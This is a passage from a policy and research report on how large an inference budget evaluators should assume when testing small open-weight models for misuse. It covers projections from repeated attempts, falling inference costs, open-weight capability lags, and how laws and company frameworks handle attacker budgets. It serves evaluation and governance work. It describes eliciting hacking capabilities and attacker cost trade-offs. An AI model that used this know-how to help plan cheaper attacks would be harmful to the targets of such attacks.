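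The projection also needs an interval, which Feng and colleagues calculate by putting the upper and lower limits of the fitted *a* into their formula. Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks within 100 attempts, and *a* is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1. The projected success rate after 10,000 attempts is 98%, with a 95% interval from 95% to 99%. But this calculation assumes that the 80% is exact and the Beta distribution is correct. The alternative model in the table above, in which 5% of tasks are impossible, gives 94%, which is outside the interval. An adequate range would cover both models and the uncertainty in the 80%.

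Finally, the evaluator should state the budget at which the projection stops being informative. This could be the budget at which the interval first includes both acceptable and unacceptable results. Suppose a developer would withhold the weights of this model if an attacker could solve 97% of the tasks. After 1,000 attempts, the interval is 90% to 96%, so the model is below the threshold. After 10,000 attempts, the interval includes 97%, so the developer can no longer use the projection to decide whether to withhold the weights.

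For a small model and a short task, the evaluator can often afford to test at larger budgets before projecting results. Long agent runs cost more, and the published evidence supports only modest projections from them.

An evaluator who has made 100 attempts per task, with some successes, can reasonably project results for the 840 runs that $1,000 buys with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But $10 million buys 8.4 million runs, which is 84,000 times the number tested, and no study has checked a forecast that extends nearly that far.

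## How long a budget chosen at release stays realistic

These dollar figures use 2026 prices, but people who download a model's weights can keep them indefinitely. If running the model becomes cheaper, or better scaffolds waste fewer attempts, one person may later be able to afford an attack that only a state could pay for at release. An evaluator therefore has to decide how many years of such improvement to allow for.

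### Same weights or equal performance

The cost of an AI task can fall because someone runs the same weights more cheaply, using better chips or serving software (the programs that run a model efficiently), or because someone switches to a newer model that does the task equally well for less. Of these, only the first makes an already released model more dangerous. The added risk from a cheaper new model comes from that model's release, and its developer can assess it then. The best-known figures on falling costs mostly measure savings from switching to newer models.

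Epoch AI took past record scores on six benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match or beat each one, up to February 2025. In the fitted trends, the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The median was 200-fold when only data from January 2024 onward was used. Matching GPT-4 on the science questions in GPQA Diamond cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. That drop of about 300-fold came from replacing GPT-4, a closed model, with Phi 4, an open-weight model of about 15 billion parameters.

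Epoch left out reasoning models, which use many more tokens per answer. Ruiloba Portilla allowed for this by measuring the total cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks combined into one score. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a median of 73-fold a year. Giving more weight to the score levels with the most precise trends raised the figure to 32,000-fold, but leaving out one level, distorted by OpenAI's unusually expensive o1, cut it to 27-fold.

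Prices fell more slowly in a larger dataset. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which also used the total cost of running each benchmark, found that the price of equal performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. For open-weight models alone, the decline was about 3-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Some of that decline came from newer models, so someone using old weights would not get all of it. The rate also depended heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

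### What it costs to run an old model

Epoch's data include several prices for the same small open-weight models at different dates, which give a rough figure for running the same weights:

| Model | Earlier price per million tokens | Later price | Decline per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | $0.56 (July 2023) | $0.22 (April 2024) | 3.5-fold |
| Llama 2 7B | $0.20 (December 2023) | $0.13 (April 2024) | 3.2-fold |

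This evidence is thin because it covers only two models over nine months or less. Hosting companies may also have cut their profit margins, which they can't keep doing for years.

The equal-performance figures also put a rough upper limit on how fast the price of running a given model falls. If a model starts out as the cheapest way to reach some score, the lowest price for that score must fall at least as fast as the model's own price, because anyone can keep using it. The 1.7-fold decline that Gundlach and colleagues found at the lowest scores therefore suggests that the price of running weak models that were already cheap in 2024 fell by no more than about 1.7-fold a year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found similarly slow declines by market tier. Prices fell about 1.9-fold a year for economy models (halving every 1.10 years) and 1.6-fold a year for mid-tier ones (halving every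 1.55 years). The models in each tier change over time, so Du's figures don't strictly track the price of running the same weights either.

Better hardware helps old models as well as new ones. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Most of that growth came from more chips, which does not by itself make a run cheaper. But the ratio of the two figures suggests that each unit of raw computing could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. Serving software is improving too. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* reports that its benchmark of agent workloads prompted more than 50 code contributions to widely used serving programs and related tools.

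Prices could also stop falling. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. Gundlach and colleagues saw the hosted price of some old models rise after the cheapest providers dropped them, and left those increases out of their analysis. An attacker who runs a small model at home avoids this problem, but until they replace their computer, only better software lowers their costs.

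On this evidence, a 3-fold yearly decline is plausible for the first year or so after release and may be too fast for later years. A 10-fold yearly decline looks too fast for the same weights unless the scaffold also improves a lot.

### When a $1 million attack costs $10,000

If an attack costs *C* today and its cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, it comes within a budget *B* after

years = log(*C* / *B*) / log(*r*)

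Suppose a developer releases a model at the start of 2027, and the compute needed to use it for a particular attack costs $1 million. An attacker working alone can spend $10,000, the top of RAND's range for a lone attacker.

| Start of year | Cost if it falls 3-fold a year | Cost if it falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2028 | $333,000 | $100,000 |
| 2029 | $111,000 | $10,000 |
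| 2030 | $37,000 | $1,000 |
| 2031 | $12,300 | $100 |
| 2032 | $4,100 | $10 |

If the cost falls 3-fold a year, it drops below $10,000 after 4.2 years, in March 2031. If it falls 10-fold a year, it reaches $10,000 after two years, at the start of 2029. At 1.7-fold a year, it would take until late 2035. An evaluator who mistakenly used Epoch's median of 50-fold a year would expect the cost to reach $10,000 within 14 months.

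Better scaffolds and further training can bring these dates forward by raising the success rate. If the price of a run falls 3-fold a year and the success rate doubles each year, the cost per success falls 6-fold a year and drops below $10,000 in the summer of 2029. Such improvements come in jumps, so their yearly rate is hard to estimate. For example, the training that Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B made it 3.5 times as likely to solve professional hacking exercises. If a run cost the same before and after, that training lowered the cost per success slightly more than a year of 3-fold price declines would. Newer models can also supply better training data and write better scaffolds for old weights.

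Other costs fall more slowly. If the attack also required $100,000 of skilled work that AI could not do, it would still cost at least $100,000 even if the computing became free.

### A newer model may get there first

By 2029 or 2031, the attacker may have no reason to use the 2027 model. A newer open-weight model may do the same task at its default settings for a few dollars. The old model's marginal risk would then be close to zero.

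Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by well under a year. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Lyptus Research had estimated the lag in offensive hacking at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. These estimates describe the best open-weight models, which are not small.

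The lag may change. In July 2026, AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that April. By late September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

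Small models take longer to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on a single top-end gaming card, which cost under $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch's 2026 scores suggest a lag of roughly 10 to 12 months. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on Epoch's general capability index in February 2026. That is between the scores of two closed models of undisclosed size, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, released in February 2025) and o3 (147.3, released in April 2025), though the margins of error on the three scores overlap. Qwen 3.5 Flash is slightly above 30 billion parameters, but its compressed weights would still fit on such a card.

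Epoch warns that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), a practitioner, expects a single gaming card to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 was itself months behind the closed frontier, so this forecast also implies a longer lag for small models, of nearly two years.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in November 2026 at a median cost of $168. If the hacking lag holds, an open-weight model will be able to do the same around May or June 2027. A model that runs on a gaming card would follow by late 2027 if the lag is 12 months, or by late 2028 if it is 24 months. Suppose that breaking into the network with a small model released at the start of 2027 cost $1 million, as in the earlier example. Even if that cost fell 10-fold a year,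 it would not reach $10,000 until 2029, and by then an attacker would probably do better with a newer small model.

This reasoning depends on what other developers do. If governments restricted open-weight releases, or leading developers stopped making them, the 2027 model could remain the best one available for years while it became cheaper to use. The lag estimates also don't cover tasks that no closed model can do yet. A developer who relies on later models to make its own irrelevant is assuming that those models will bring the danger instead, which lowers the marginal risk of its release but not the absolute risk.

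### Choosing a period

An evaluator can assess the model at today's budget, project the budget over a set period, or reassess the model on a schedule after release.

A budget based on current prices requires no forecast, and other people can check it. It suits a model that newer ones will replace within months, but it ignores later improvements in chips, software and scaffolds.

To project a budget, the evaluator multiplies what the attacker can spend by the expected decline in cost over the period. For an attacker with $10,000, this gives the amount of computing to assume, at the prices on the day of release:

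| Period after release | Decline of 1.7-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 year | $17,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 years | $29,000 | $90,000 | $1 million |
| 5 years | $142,000 | $2.4 million | $1 billion |

The choice of rate changes the budget by a factor of about six over one year and about 7,000 over five years, so a five-year projection mostly reflects the evaluator's guess about the rate.

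The period can reasonably end when a comparable newer model appears, which the evidence suggests takes one or two years for small models. If inference prices fall 3-fold each year, that would justify assuming $30,000 to $90,000 per task at today's prices instead of $10,000. Forecasts from repeated attempts have worked reasonably well over budget increases of that size. An evaluator who cares about absolute risk, or doubts that open-weight releases will continue, has reason to choose a longer period.

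The period to consider also depends on the kind of harm. Software makers fix flaws, as Mozilla did in October, so by the time a hacking task becomes cheaper, its targets may no longer be vulnerable. A biological threat may remain usable for much longer, which is a reason to consider a longer period for biology than for hacking.

Retesting a model after release replaces some of the forecasting with measurement. The evaluator can repeat the tests each year with current prices and the best available scaffolds. The developer still needs a projected budget at release because it cannot recall open weights after a bad result, but later tests can correct the projection for its next model. If a developer assumed that the cost per success would fall 3-fold in a year and then measured a 6-fold fall, it could test its next model at $60,000 per task instead of $30,000.

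## What safety frameworks and laws say about the attacker's budget

None of the main AI laws or company safety frameworks requires a developer to test at a specific inference budget, such as $10,000 per task. At most, the developer must match a realistic attacker in its tests, and it decides who that attacker is and how much they would spend. The laws also apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing, which excludes nearly all small ones.

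### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means roughly the most capable models on the market. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later, according to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them.

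Appendix 3.2 of the Code's safety chapter comes closest to addressing an attacker's budget. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. The examples include adapting "test-time compute" (the inference budget), scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

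The appendix gives no figure, so a developer worried about a lone fraudster could test at $1,000 per task and one worried about a state at $10 million, and both could argue that they had matched the attacker. The demand for state-of-the-art elicitation may be stricter, because AISI now tests at 50 or 100 million tokens, and a developer that stopped at 2.5 million would have trouble defending its method as state of the art.

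The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also includes an opening principle that risk assessments should cover the compute available at inference time, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee it. Developers must also run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, and inference compute is one of the suggested triggers. A developer might retest, for instance, whenever it lets users run the model ten times longer. For an open-weight model, this trigger works only before release, because afterwards the developer can't see how long anyone runs it.

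Two other principles affect the choice of budget. Developers should consider where research and development are heading when they identify risks, which supports allowing for cheaper inference in later years. They may also use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. A simple test might therefore be enough for a very weak model, but a handful of failed attempts would not conclusively rule out such a risk.

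### Why small models fall below the trigger

These duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

A common approximation for training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × (parameters used per token) × (training tokens)

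A model that uses all of its 30 billion parameters for every token would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 56 trillion training tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, so a model like it would need about 460 trillion. The table compares the EU trigger with the one in California's 2025 frontier AI law and two that MIRI has proposed for an international agreement to halt superintelligence development.

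| Trigger (operations) | Origin | Tokens needed at 30 billion parameters | Tokens needed at 3.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI proposal: approval and oversight | 56 billion | 460 billion |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI proposal: prohibition | 5.6 trillion | 46 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 56 trillion | 460 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | California's 2025 law | 560 trillion | 4,600 trillion |

Some small models are already close to the EU's training-compute threshold. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens, which puts the 32-billion-parameter version at roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers are also training smaller models for longer. Ruiloba Portilla found that models are shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute.

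But the people who drafted the EU safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the Code, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones. If the Commission raises that threshold, small models will be even further below it.

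An attacker's inference does not count towards the trigger of 10²⁵ operations. Even if it did, few attackers would reach it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 100-million-token run with a 30-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. An attacker would need nearly 1.7 million such runs to reach the trigger.

### Could a different trigger reach them?

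Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that heavy inference could undermine training-compute triggers. In one example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference performs like a model trained with 10²⁷. The first model would be below the EU trigger and the second far above it.

At present the law can classify a model before anyone uses it. Adding inference to the trigger would make that classification depend on each user's behaviour, so the same downloaded file could be exempt on one computer and regulated on another. Ord also considers a lower training trigger, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models that developers have trained to benefit from long inference. This would still classify the model rather than its use, but Ord thinks it would be more complicated and leave fewer clear boundaries.

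Ruiloba Portilla thinks training-compute triggers remain useful, because models trained with more compute need fewer tokens to reach the same score. On this view, regulators should also consider a model's size and the capability that inference can add. But the analysis concerns the most capable systems, and its conclusion that a small model would struggle to catch up with a frontier model is little reassurance about fraud, which may not need frontier capability.

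A trigger low enough to cover small models would also cover a great deal of ordinary work. At 10²² operations, it would include a 30-billion-parameter model trained on only 56 billion tokens, far fewer than modern language models use. Puri objects to limits on access to computing because they would also affect ordinary work. A trigger that only required registration would harm such work less than one that restricted it, but someone would still have to handle the registrations.

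Any fixed trigger also lets through more capable models over time. Puri examined the scores of more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that some developers tune their models to such benchmarks, so the real improvement may be smaller.

### US laws and guidance

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was an early attempt to account for an attacker's effort in law. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. A copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations still counted as a derivative of the original model, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing catastrophic harm. The developer would have had to plan for an attacker who could use up to that much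 compute for further training.

On H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost roughly $95 million at the rental price in Wei and colleagues' study, far more than the seven-figure sum in OpenAI's worst-case test. But the bill limited only the computing used for fine-tuning and did not set an inference budget for tests. It also left out small models, which Newsom gave as one reason for the veto. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

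California's later law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks but lets them choose the test budget.

Three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of frontier models, according to Transformer. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so it would not require developers to use a set inference budget in tests. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could ease outside testers' complaints about too little time and access. Under either the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act, test results could depend heavily on how much inference the evaluators used.

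The US standards agency NIST has published draft guidance on misuse that may cover some small models. It cites a definition of "dual-use foundation model" from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. The definition covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model with 7 billion parameters is too small to qualify, but one with 20 or 30 billion might. The word "easily" sets a rough limit on the attacker's effort, but the definition does not quantify it.

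CAISI, part of NIST, publishes budgets for its own tests, as it did for GLM-5.2, but developers do not have to adopt them.

### What the leading companies promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests meant to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, they should also fine-tune the model. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound and reassesses its evaluations as elicitation methods improve.

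OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify how many attempts, tokens or dollars an attacker has. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, notes more generally that it leaves out the details of the capability tests. In biology, the attacker at the "High" level is a novice with basic technical training, but the framework does not state how much money or time the novice has. In hacking, the "High" level describes what the model can do without specifying an attacker. The gpt-oss researchers therefore chose the seven-figure budget in their study themselves, and the same wording could also have fitted a much poorer attacker.

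Whether a model reaches "High" in hacking can depend on the missing budget figure. One way to qualify is to automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, did something close to this on AISI's Zero Energy network, but it would probably have failed with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

Cost does appear in the framework's test for which risks OpenAI tracks. A harm has to be "net new", meaning that it was not already possible with existing tools at that scale, for that kind of attacker or at that cost. A model that only made a familiar attack much cheaper could therefore create a new risk in OpenAI's terms. This reasoning is close to Irregular's argument for measuring cost per success.

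The framework also says that when OpenAI makes a smaller or compressed version of a model that was below "High", the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think it is much more capable. This exception is sensible when the new version is weaker and stays on OpenAI's servers. However, OpenAI lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment.

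OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the EU and California rules, does not include an inference budget either. It does include a safety margin, in that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This margin could partly make up for a small test budget if OpenAI applied it whenever zero successes in testing did not statistically rule out a dangerous success rate.

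The second document covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the first starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The second also specifies an attacker for hacking, because its second risk tier includes models that give substantial help to small organisations. But it applies only to models that the two laws cover, so a small open-weight model from OpenAI would normally come under only the Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy.

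In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise that policy, after early evidence that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking capability. The announcement covers isolating, monitoring and aligning powerful models during development and sets no budget for misuse tests. In November 2026 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse, but its summary mentions no test budget. One of the new controls can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, but OpenAI could not use it on a downloaded model.

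The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, tied the attacker's assumed budget to the model's training cost. A model qualified for stricter safeguards if it had certain dangerous capabilities, either immediately or after improvements costing less than 1% of what it cost to train. The limit was $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. For a small model that cost $500,000, the same rule would assume an attacker with only $5,000, even though the money attackers have doesn't depend on what the model cost to train.

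By 2025 Anthropic had replaced the percentage with a more general standard. Its evaluators had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. They also had to consider what scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting might add. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also provided for testing models with scaffolding and other additions, so that the tests would reflect the systems people were likely to build. Neither company specified the attacker's budget in tokens or dollars.

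### What open-weight developers disclose

Developers can publish the inference budgets they used in testing even when no rule requires it. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies, including the open-weight developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, had disclosed about elicitation by late 2025. For Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted flexible token limits in hacking tests and some biological and chemical results that allowed five attempts. Such details help readers judge how strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks a capability. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed published scores and found that few included them.

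Among open-weight developers, OpenAI provided the most detailed example with its 2025 gpt-oss release, publishing both the attacker's budget it assumed and the number of attempts behind its hacking scores. The detailed budgets for GLM-5.2, a 2026 release that is not small, come from independent tests by AISI and CAISI. Such tests are valuable, but they often come after release.

According to The Next Web, Moonshot lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% by removing cyberattack material from its training data. The model is a successor to Moonshot's very large open-weight models, and its predecessor had scored 33%. Unlike a filter on a hosted service, a gap in the model's knowledge remains when someone downloads the weights, although an attacker can try to fill it with further training.

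How much protection the lower score represents depends on the attacker's budget. If every task in the test were equally difficult and attempts were independent, a second attempt would raise 81% to 96%, which is above the original score. If removing the material made some tasks impossible, more attempts would not help with those. Either case could produce the same 81%, so Moonshot would need to publish results for each task at several budgets to show what the removal achieved.

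The table compares the main texts with OpenAI's and CAISI's published tests.

| Text or test | Attacker assumed | Budget stated | Reach over small open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Potential misusers of the model | None | Only above 10²⁵ training operations, or if the Commission designates the model |
| California's 2025 law | Left to the developer | None | Only above 10²⁶ training operations |
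| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Someone who fine-tunes a copy | Less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning; none for inference | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The adversary in its threat model, such as a novice in biology | None | OpenAI's own releases, if they might reach a risk threshold |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Novices in biology, small organisations in hacking | None | Only models that the EU and California laws cover |
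| Anthropic's policy (2025) | Realistic attackers | None | Anthropic's own models only |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | People building systems with the model | None | Google's own models only |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss study (2025) | A skilled group that can train the model further | Seven-figure computing budget; 12 attempts per hacking exercise | Tested gpt-oss-120b, which is not small |
| CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 (2026) | Someone using a generic scaffold | One million weighted tokens per puzzle; 300 messages per browser task | CAISI could apply the method to any model |
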